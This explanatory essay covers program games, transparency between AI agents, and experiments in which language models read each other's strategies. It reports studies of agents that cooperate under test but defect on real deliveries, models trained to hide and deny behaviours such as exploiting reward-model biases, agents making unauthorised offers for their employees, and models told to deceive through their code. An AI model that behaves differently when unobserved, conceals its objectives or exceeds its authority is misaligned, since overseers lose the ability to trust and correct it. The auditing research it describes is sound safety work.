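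*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* considers the objection that no simulation could be convincing, for example because simulated consciousness is not real consciousness. It replies that an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which could in principle be identical in a simulation and in reality. It takes the practical difficulty of making a simulation convincing more seriously. In its example, Alice and Bob each authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads the amounts donated in the simulations nested below it and outputs a number. Cecile runs the simulations on her own computer and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output. If her computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its output will determine a real donation.

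If the agents had to make the payments themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. According to the paper, such simulation will probably become much harder as agents exchange more information with the outside world. The paper does not settle which agents could be capable enough for a task and still simple enough to simulate without their noticing.

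## How much must be visible

The programs M, DupocBot and the grounded FairBot all read or run their counterpart's complete program. Real agents rarely get that much access. A company may let outsiders query its model without showing them the weights, or two agents may know only that the same developer built them both. Whether such *partial transparency* can make cooperation stable depends on what each side sees.

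### From no information to the full program

Duclaux and colleagues use a *transparency map* to describe the information each program receives about the other. The players choose programs from a finite list that they both know. The map takes the program B submits and returns a belief, which is a probability for each program on the list. A's program receives this belief instead of B's text and uses it to choose an act. When A submits P and B submits Q, A's program receives the belief τ_A(Q) and B's program receives τ_B(P), so A does run(P, τ_A(Q)) and B does run(Q, τ_B(P)).

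If each map returns the same belief whatever the other player submits, A's program gets no information about B's, so A knows at submission what its program will do. Choosing a program is then the same as choosing an act, and the players are playing the base game. If each map instead gives probability 1 to the other player's actual program, they are playing the program game. Mutual defection is an equilibrium under every map, as it is in the program game.

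A program designed to read a full text needs a way to handle uncertainty. Duclaux and colleagues have it work out what it would do against each program on the list and add up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least a fixed number, its *caution level*. Suppose DupocBot receives probabilities of 0.7 for another DupocBot, 0.2 for CooperateBot and 0.1 for DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 0.9. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.95. Unlike the original, this version of DupocBot can be exploited, because a misleading map could return the same probabilities when the counterpart is DefectBot.

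### Changes that the other side cannot see

Some information about the counterpart makes no difference to the outcome. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its act without changing what its counterpart sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any act, the list must contain a program that looks the same to the counterpart as the submitted one and does that act when it receives that belief.

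A short proof shows that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria (those in which each player submits a definite program) produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the base game.

1. Suppose A and B have submitted programs that form an equilibrium, and that these programs do acts a and b.
2. Let x be A's best act in the base game when B does b. A could submit a program that looks the same to B's program and does x on the belief that A's program is receiving.
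3. B's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still do b. A would then get its payoff from x against b.
4. A can't gain by switching, because the programs are in equilibrium. So a must already be a best act against b.
5. The same argument applies to B, so a and b form an equilibrium of the base game.
6. In the other direction, players can reproduce any pure equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always do the acts in question.

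In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. This holds even if only one player can deviate undetectably. If that player is B, then by steps 1 to 4, B defects in any pure equilibrium. A would then get −1 by cooperating, but it can guarantee itself at least 0 with a program that always defects. So A defects too, even if B can read every line of A's program.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that black-box testing can leave this gap. Like an agent that recognises a simulation, B's program could hand over the computing time in every test but keep it when the delivery is real.

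The theorem implies that information helps only if it bears on what the counterpart will do. A large amount of other information may be useless. Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the counterpart's identity a signal removes on average, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), if every program is equally likely beforehand. Two small examples show how far this measure can be from what matters:

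- A list contains 16 programs in eight pairs. The two programs in each pair look identical but do opposite acts on every belief. A signal that identifies the pair removes 3 of the 4 bits of uncertainty, so transparency is 0.75. Both players still have undetectable deviations, and both defect.
- A list contains eight programs, including DupocBot and DefectBot. A signal reveals only whether the counterpart is DupocBot, which removes about 0.54 of 3 bits, so transparency is 0.18. Two DupocBots now cooperate even if their caution level is 1. A player who submits anything else faces defection, because its program might be DefectBot.

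### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how cooperation changes as transparency increases. They used the payoffs and eight programs from their population simulation with full transparency. The programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run the counterpart against simple opponents. One of these four runs the counterpart against CooperateBot and copies the counterpart's move. All eight programs have the same caution level in any one run.

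The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the actual one. With behavioural signals, resemblance depends on how many opponents the two programs act differently against. With code signals, it depends on how many edits are needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code. For each caution level, the researchers raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and listed the equilibria at each step. The table gives the lowest transparency at which some equilibrium has both players always cooperating.

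| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. At low caution levels, code signals support cooperation with less transparency than behavioural signals do, but the reverse is true at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9. Once full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, it remains one at every higher level of transparency.

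The researchers also repeated the population simulation at each level of transparency. At and above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, nearly all populations settled on mutual defection, and the rest, in a few narrow ranges of low behavioural transparency, kept cycling among four programs.

At a caution level of 1, every program except CooperateBot always defects, even at a transparency of 0.99. This is because the experiment constructs beliefs so that, below full transparency, each belief gives at least a small probability to every program on the list. A program with a caution level of 1 therefore cooperates only if it would cooperate with all eight, and only CooperateBot would. In the DupocBot example above, much less information was enough because the signal ruled out DefectBot completely.

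The other thresholds also depend on the programs' decision rule. Each belief assigns its highest probability to the program that the counterpart submitted. A program that picked out the most probable candidate could therefore identify its counterpart at any transparency above 0, and could use this to cooperate with its own copies. None of the eight programs does this, because they only add up probabilities. So the thresholds reflect how these eight programs use their beliefs, and a longer list of programs might lower them considerably.

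The transparency measure treats all eight programs as equally likely beforehand, which may not be true of real populations of agents. The results also assume that certain proofs about failed searches are too long for the programs' budgets. Whether they are is an open question in logic, the same one that left some of DupocBot's contests undecided. If those proofs fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and then returns. More transparency could therefore remove a cooperative equilibrium, and Duclaux and colleagues leave open when this can happen in general.

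### A single similarity score

Oesterheld and colleagues let each agent see only a single score, which measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the score it sees is no higher than that threshold. The score is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each agent.

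If both players submit a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9. The distance between the thresholds is now 0.1, so A's agent cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, and B's only if its noise is at most 0.9. With the base game's payoffs, A gains 0.2 on average by cooperating less often but loses 0.3 because B cooperates less often too, so A's payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. Lowering the threshold further reduces A's payoff more, and raising it makes B's agent defect more often without any gain to A. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

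The noise makes this equilibrium harder to sustain. A small change in A's threshold reduces A's cooperation twice as much as B's, so the benefit of receiving cooperation must be at least twice the cost of giving it. In the base game, the benefit is three times the cost. Other pairs of equal thresholds between 0 and 1 are also equilibria, but they produce cooperation only some of the time. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both agents always defect.

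A score that never varies leaves only the equilibria of the base game, as a constant transparency map does. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a score with two values, 0 and 1, can support every outcome that gives each player at least its security level. The score is 0 if both players have submitted the agreed policies. If either has submitted something else, the score is 1 and the other player's agent punishes. One bit is enough here because it indicates whether both players submitted the agreed policies, which M checks by comparing texts.

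However, a score that supports very unequal terms may rate two different policies as alike and two copies of the same policy as different, so it hardly measures similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore consider scores that treat both players alike, are lowest for exact copies, and reveal little when they are high. If the game is also symmetric and each player's act adds a separate amount to each payoff, as in the base game, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. This is because a player who was doing worse could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The result rules out agreements like the one in which A got 2.5 and B got 0.5, which full transparency allows.

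Agents that learn may still fail to find the cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means producing the values of a complicated function. When two random networks took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. A network gains by cooperating with similar networks only if its counterpart already does so, which a random network doesn't. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both a copy of itself and random networks. In 26 of these, the pair settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

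In these examples, the score affects the outcome because each player has committed to a policy beforehand and the counterpart's policy responds to the score. A score could also influence an agent that is still free to choose, if the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) models this with b, the probability that the counterpart will change strategy in the same way as the agent. If both agents are cooperating in the base game, switching to defection is worth 3(1 − b), which is no better than the 2 from continued cooperation when b is at least 1/3. If both are defecting, switching to cooperation is worth 2b − (1 − b), or 3b − 1, which is better than the 0 from continued defection when b is above 1/3. Mutual defection is therefore unstable when b is above 1/3, whereas it always remains an equilibrium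 when players submit policies. An agent that follows causal decision theory would reject this reasoning and defect at any score.

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that they were playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and how similar the other agent was to them, as a percentage. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and went back to defecting at higher scores.

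The source of the score made little difference. Two models even responded to random scores, and three cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A random or unavailable score contains no information about the counterpart's act, so an agent that cooperates because of it has no protection against a counterpart that defects.

### Believing that a change might be noticed

Cooperation requires even less to be visible when players are translucent in Capraro and Halpern's sense, meaning that they think others may notice a change of strategy. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) give the example of two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. A firm holds back if the probability of a leak, multiplied by the cost of being sued in return, exceeds its gain from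 suing. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

The players don't need to know each other's programs, and no program has to carry out a conditional rule. But the theory rules out very little, because it allows almost any belief about how others would respond. Halpern and Pass consider the case where everyone is rational, believes that everyone would remain rational if anyone changed strategy, and so on. They show that even this excludes a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. They then repeat the test on the strategies that remain. In the base game, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield 0, so the test excludes neither.

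A player's belief may also be false. If A wrongly thinks B would notice a plan to defect, A cooperates even though B can see nothing. A cooperates only until it discovers its mistake, and until then B can get 3 by defecting. A transparency map avoids this problem because it describes what each side actually sees.

### What openness gives away

An agent that lets others inspect it may reveal more than whether it will cooperate. A purchasing agent's code could contain the highest price its owner will pay, and a seller who read it could demand that price. The owner then has a reason to refuse inspection, even if inspection would help the two sides reach an agreement.

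*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* illustrates this with two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Country 2 will then accept no less than 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Suppose also that country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.3, it expects 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. It therefore offers 0.3, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong. In that war, country 2 gets 0.7 on average and country 1 gets 0.1, so together they lose 0.2 of the territory's value.

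Country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of its two sites is the weak point. Country 1 wouldn't launch a surprise attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. If it knew which site was weak, it would attack. If country 2 proved its strength, it would be offered only 0.7, which is what it expects from war anyway, and it would then suffer the attack as well, so it keeps the inspectors out.

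A conditional promise to disclose can solve this problem, but a promise to disclose everything unconditionally doesn't. Suppose country 2 discloses its strength and its weak point only if country 1 has committed to offering a strong opponent 0.8 and to not attacking the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 gets 0.2 instead of 0.1.

In the general version, each player submits a device that controls both what it discloses and how it acts. Each agreed device discloses its player's private information only to players who have also submitted the agreed devices. If everyone has submitted them, the players carry out the agreement. If one player has submitted something else, the others share information among themselves and punish that player, revealing nothing to it because the punishment may work only if its target is uninformed. The paper proves that such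 devices can support any achievable payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect under the harshest such punishment.

Verification matters as well as secrecy. If country 2 could only claim to be strong, a weak country 2 would make the same claim to get the larger share. An earlier theorem by Forges therefore covered only agreements under which no player gains by lying about its private information. Verified disclosure removes the need for this restriction because the agreement can depend on the facts themselves.

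The paper's version of the grounded FairBot discloses if it finds that the other programs will disclose and cooperate, and it has a small chance of disclosing without checking. A player can therefore gain slightly by deviating, because it may occasionally learn something it should not have.

A counterpart that reads an agent's source code to check its disclosure rule may also find the agent's private information there. The paper suggests storing the code for the private information separately from the code for the strategy, so that the agent can reveal only the strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only the acts and disclosures that the devices permit. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

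Both suggestions require agents to recognise each other's commitments. In a neural network, a commitment may be implicit in the weights. According to the paper, independently trained agents probably could not understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinated.

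## Experiments with programs and language models that read each other

Programs that cooperate by comparing texts or finding proofs never mistake a defector for a cooperator, but other readers make mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues calculated how much information eight programs need for stable cooperation, but they supplied that information directly. Other researchers have tested whether a reader can extract it from another agent's strategy, and what agents do once they have it.

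### Two tournaments for hand-written programs

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, includes a sample entry that tests its opponent by running it against a particular program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. Two copies of this entry reach a decision quickly because the test program doesn't run anything itself. But a program can easily exploit the entry by cooperating with that test program and defecting against everyone else. With the base game's payoffs, the exploiter gets 3 and the sample entry gets −1.

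*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes a tournament with 21 entries, in which the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponent's code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Luck may explain their order, but no program that read its opponent's code did better than they did. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, attributes this to the difficulty of analysing code. In the discussion of an earlier forum post, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, he explains that a program has to be complex to analyse other programs, and that this complexity makes it hard for them to analyse.

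A second tournament, in 2014, gave programs a built-in command for running their opponents but did not let them see the opponents' code. This made prediction easier, but it ruled out programs like M, which have to compare texts.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read code even if its author didn't design it for them to analyse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the strategies to check the predictions.

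A strategy's name or comments might reveal the answer, so the researchers also prepared a "masked" version of the code without comments or informative class names, and an "obfuscated" version in which every name was a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
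| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models lost little accuracy when the names were removed, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on partly random strategies.

This test is easier than reading an opponent in a program game because the model only has to predict how a strategy treats a fixed, simple partner, not how it would treat the model's own program. The answer is also a poor guide to which strategies one should cooperate with. M and PrudentBot would both count as uncooperative here because they defect against an unconditional cooperator, although each cooperates with its own copies.

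An average score also says little about an opponent that chooses its code in order to mislead the reader. Suppose A cooperates with any program that its model judges cooperative, and the model wrongly accepts 12% of defectors. If B submits a defecting program picked at random, A loses 1 about one time in eight. If B can search for a defecting program that the model misreads, B can submit that program every time, and A always loses 1. DupocBot doesn't have this weakness, because code that it can't analyse makes it defect. (Auditors who look for a concealed objective in a trained model face a similar problem.)

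Hiding the code doesn't fully prevent inspection either. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) had twelve models watch hidden programs play games such as poker and then write code to reproduce their behaviour. The models could also write opponents to draw out informative moves, which mainly helped the stronger models. Across 75 hidden programs, the best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap in behaviour between a simple starting program and the hidden one, and the weakest closed 34%. The models then used the reconstructed code to write strategies against the hidden program, and the weaker models in particular did better with it than without it.

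These games were competitive, and only one side read the other. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn enough about an opponent to beat it more often, but A would need to know more than that to trust B. A reconstruction based on past games may be wrong about a situation that never came up in them, such as the one delivery in which B plans to keep the computing time.

### Programs that models write for each other

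Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had one model, Kimi-K2, write the programs for both sides of a game. At each of ten stages, both players submitted a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

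Each submitted program received its opponent's current code and could respond to it, as in the program game. But the model writing the program saw only the opponent's code from the previous stage, so it had to predict what the opponent would submit next.

Some players were told simply to maximize their payoff. A second, cooperative group was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was told to deceive where it helped, including in how they wrote their code. All three types generally did best against the cooperative players, who lost only a moderate amount to the other two. The deceptive players tried to exploit others most often, according to another model that classified the programs, and only they wrote misleading programs at all often. Even so, they did not do much better than their opponents.

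The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. The model still responded to its opponent, since only about 10% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one, but it increasingly did so by rewriting its own program between stages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up as variants of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. Repetition can sustain cooperation without any inspection, so these results are little evidence of what reading code would add in a one-shot game.

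Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximizers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call such outcomes approximate program equilibria. However, the simulation covers only three sets of instructions, not every possible program. All the language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both reading and misleading each other.

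### Strategies in plain English

Glass replaces programs with short texts that anyone can read. In his game, one player, the "dictator", has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's text says when to share, which may depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

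An amount v is worth ln(1 + v) to a player, so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. When two strategies each play both roles once, their total payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Glass's tournament, nine strategies played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. The table shows how many of the nine each strategy shared with, and how many shared with it.

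| Strategy | Shares with | Gave | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those that would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators that are not "overly generous" | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | those that would share with an unconditional giver | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | those that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | those that seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
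| Universalizability | those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | those whose choices depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Mirror gave eight more shares than Selfish, which lowered its payoff by 5.4, but it received seven more, which raised its payoff by 24. Because receiving a share adds about five times as much as giving one takes away, a strategy loses much more when others wrongly take it for a selfish one than when it wrongly shares. A strategy therefore benefits from having a text that others will understand.

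The exact ranking depends on these nine strategies, and the top two are so close that one different decision could reverse their order. The general result also depends on how players value the money. If 60 units were worth twice as much as 30, the dictator would lose as much by sharing as the recipient gained, and mutual sharing would have no advantage over mutual taking. Glass finds that selfishness wins when a half share is worth less than half of the whole.

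### Two ways to treat unconditional givers

If every strategy in a population is cooperative, an unconditional giver does as well as a conditional cooperator. Givers can then become common, and the more of them there are, the more a selfish newcomer can earn. Cooperation coalition discourages unconditional giving by taking from the givers, while Chivalry deters exploitation by taking from anyone who would take from a giver.

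So when Cooperation coalition and Chivalry meet, each takes everything from the other. Each gets 4.11 over the two roles, when both could have had 6.87 by sharing. Each text describes its rule accurately and the judge applies it correctly, so the outcome isn't due to a misunderstanding. Both rules reward cooperation and punish selfishness, but they disagree about how to treat a third party. Transparency reveals this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

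Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and the unconditional givers almost disappeared. In the rest, Chivalry survived, Cooperation coalition nearly died out, and Generous kept about a sixth of the population. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes, so the choice on which Chivalry and Cooperation coalition conflict has little effect on how well the population does.

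### What the judge contributes

Two other models judged the same 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether Intelligence counts as a reciprocator. A reader can therefore apply short, honest texts consistently without formal proofs.

But the judge also makes some of the decisions that the players would have to make for themselves. When Mirror meets its own copy, mutual sharing and mutual taking fit its rule equally well, and nothing in its text determines which to choose. All three judges chose sharing. In a similar case that Glass prints in full, the judge reasoned that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate when they meet. A model acting for one of the players might choose differently.

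More importantly, the judge carries out every strategy as written. No dictator can publish Mirror and then keep the money, so the tournament gives agents the binding commitment they lack in the base game. It shows which published rules do well when everyone has to follow them, but not whether agents would follow them by choice.

A commenter on Glass's forum post predicted that the best entries would manipulate the judge into favouring them, regardless of what the other strategy was. Glass replied that he reviews entries by hand and rejects clear attempts to do this. Two agents that read each other directly would have no third party to screen out such attempts.

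### Agents that learn while they can see each other

In these experiments, someone writes a strategy and submits it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) instead studied agents that find their strategies by trial and adjustment. Two agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, adjusted their strategies slightly in whichever direction would raise their expected payoff, and played again. Each could predict the other's action and respond to it. Like the grounded FairBot, each had to act without predicting some of the time, on average at least once in a thousand times.

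Agents that treated their opponent's strategy as fixed learned to defect, even when they started close to the grounded FairBot. Against an opponent close to the grounded FairBot, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids the risk of retaliation. But as the agent stops responding to defection, its opponent has less reason to cooperate, and cooperation declines after a few hundred adjustments.

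Hutter got a different result with agents that also considered how their own strategy would affect the opponent's next adjustment. Such an agent keeps responding to defection because it can predict that the opponent will otherwise learn to defect. With payoffs of 30 each for mutual cooperation and 10 each for mutual defection, these agents averaged about 29. Only the agents that treated their opponent as fixed failed to reach cooperative equilibria, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study as showing that transparent learners in general fail to do so.

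Foresight was less helpful in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A learner with foresight could commit to driving straight and so teach its opponent to swerve. When both tried this, they sometimes crashed, which is the worst outcome for both.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculated how strongly agents must respond to each other for simple learning to lead towards cooperation. Each agent has a single adjustable number, θ. Agent A cooperates with probability

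1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A + γθ_B)),

and B's formula is the same with A and B swapped. The constant γ measures how strongly each agent's behaviour depends on the other's number. If γ is 0, neither responds to the other.

Suppose both numbers start near 0, so each agent cooperates about half the time. If A raises its number slightly, its own chance of cooperating rises by a small amount x, and B's rises by γx. In the base game, A loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 when B cooperates, so the change is worth 3γx − x to A. A therefore learns to cooperate more if γ is above 1/3 and less if it is below. Translucent players have the same threshold in the base game.

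The threshold describes only the initial direction of learning, and the agents don't choose γ. Todorov and colleagues also let networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that started above the threshold reached cooperation, but networks that started with no response to either number did not reliably reach it. The random networks that Oesterheld and colleagues trained on similarity scores also did not reliably reach cooperation.

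### Offers between agents that cannot inspect each other

Today, agents that work for different people mostly rely on ordinary messages. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divide up tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each privately told colleagues that they want to avoid working with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them has to work with him, so their agents compete for the other task. The agents could message but not inspect each other.

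Across nine models, 31 of the 180 agents acting for Alice or Carol offered the other employee a favour, such as reviewing her work or taking something over later. No employee had authorised any of these offers. One agent promised access to meetings that its own employee didn't attend. Claude Opus 5 made such offers in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Most offers did not explicitly require the other employee to take the task with Bob in return.

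An agent mentioned an offer among its reasons for giving way in only one run. This doesn't show that the agents distrusted the offers, because a small favour may have been too little in return for working with Bob. The result also comes from a single scenario. Still, reading the code of Alice's agent would not have been enough for Carol's agent to check an offer, because Alice would have had to do the favour herself and had never agreed to it.

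## What inspection can establish about a trained model's objective

Each strategy in Glass's tournament was a short text that stated its own rule, but a trained model has no such text. If B is a language model, A could have a complete copy of B and still not know whether B will hand over the computing time in return for the dataset.

A language model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers. It then multiplies and adds these numbers over many layers, using billions of fixed weights, and ends with a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Programmers write the instructions for this arithmetic, but training sets the weights by repeatedly changing them slightly in whatever direction improves a score. Nobody writes a line such as "when the dataset arrives, release the computing time". If B releases it, a very large number of weights contribute to that choice, and many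 of them also help B with unrelated tasks.

Knowing which score the developer used in training would not establish B's objective. Levine warns against assuming that a model trained to earn a reward will pursue that reward in use, especially if conditions differ from those in training. Suppose B's developer rewarded it for paying, but only on deliveries that the developer checked. B could have learned to pay its debts or to pay when someone is checking, and either habit would have earned the full reward.

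### Limits on any inspector

No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever keep the computing time. A checker that could do this could also determine whether any program P finishes, by checking a new program that runs P without giving P access to the computing time and then keeps the time if P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so the checker cannot exist. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that the same limit applies to every property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do.

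Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. DupocBot, for example, is simple enough for other programs to prove whether it will cooperate with them. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, so an inspector could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. An agent that keeps notes and runs other programs has no fixed list of inputs to try.

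Inspectors therefore test a sample. Suppose A simulates 300 deliveries and B pays every time. If B withheld payment at random on 1% of deliveries, it would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time, so A can be fairly confident that B withholds payment less often than that. This assumes the real delivery resembles the simulated ones. If B withholds payment only for unusually valuable datasets, and the simulations included none, A would not detect this from the tests.

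Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built models with gaps of this kind. One warned users about obvious dangers unless its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways of prompting five such models to reveal their hidden behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model for each prompting method. The models revealed the behaviour no more often than control models that didn't have it.

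Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to determine its objective. Levine describes how behaviour can reveal an agent's beliefs if its objective is already known. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one can work. An experimenter varies the probability α that the factor is present and notes when the agent changes its choice. Suppose the agent wants only to cure the patient, believes that treatment X can work only with the factor and Y only without it, and switches to X when α rises above 0.4. If x and y are the cure rates it expects when each treatment can work, then 0.4x = 0.6y, so x is 1.5 times y.

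Another agent might expect equal cure rates but value a cure by X 1.5 times as much, perhaps because X's manufacturer pays it. That agent would switch at the same point. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this method to an agent's whole causal model of its environment, but the theorem also requires the objective to be known. A cannot assume B's objective, because that is what A is trying to find out.

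### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers measure how well inspection works by giving a model a hidden aim or habit and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers made an open replica using invented documents, examples of the behaviour, and a further stage of training that discouraged the model from disclosing its aim.

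*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the 2025 study found the model's concealed objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model had 52 biases to uncover and that the teams spent tens of researcher-hours on the task. So people can sometimes find a concealed objective, but this evidence comes from only one model and four teams.

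Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught some versions with example conversations and others with documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to admit to it. Another language model, the auditor, questions each version and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right, so a successful one can include nine false accusations. Every version has a hidden behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often the auditor would accuse a harmless model.

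### What the model says about itself

The easiest way to inspect a model is to ask it about its behaviour. Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models readily described their hidden behaviour before they were trained not to disclose it, but rarely did so afterwards. An admission can therefore be useful evidence, but a denial is weak evidence if the model may have learned to deny things.

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make self-description more dependable. They trained several hundred models with known habits, then trained one small set of extra weights that causes each of these models to describe its own habit. These weights can also be attached to a new model with the same base. With this tool, the auditor succeeded on 59% of attempts in the AuditBench test, compared with 53% for the next best tool they compared.

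With the extra weights, the replica of the 2025 model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without them. But it never reported that it was trying to score well with the reward model. An inspector could learn much about B's behavior this way and still miss the objective behind it.

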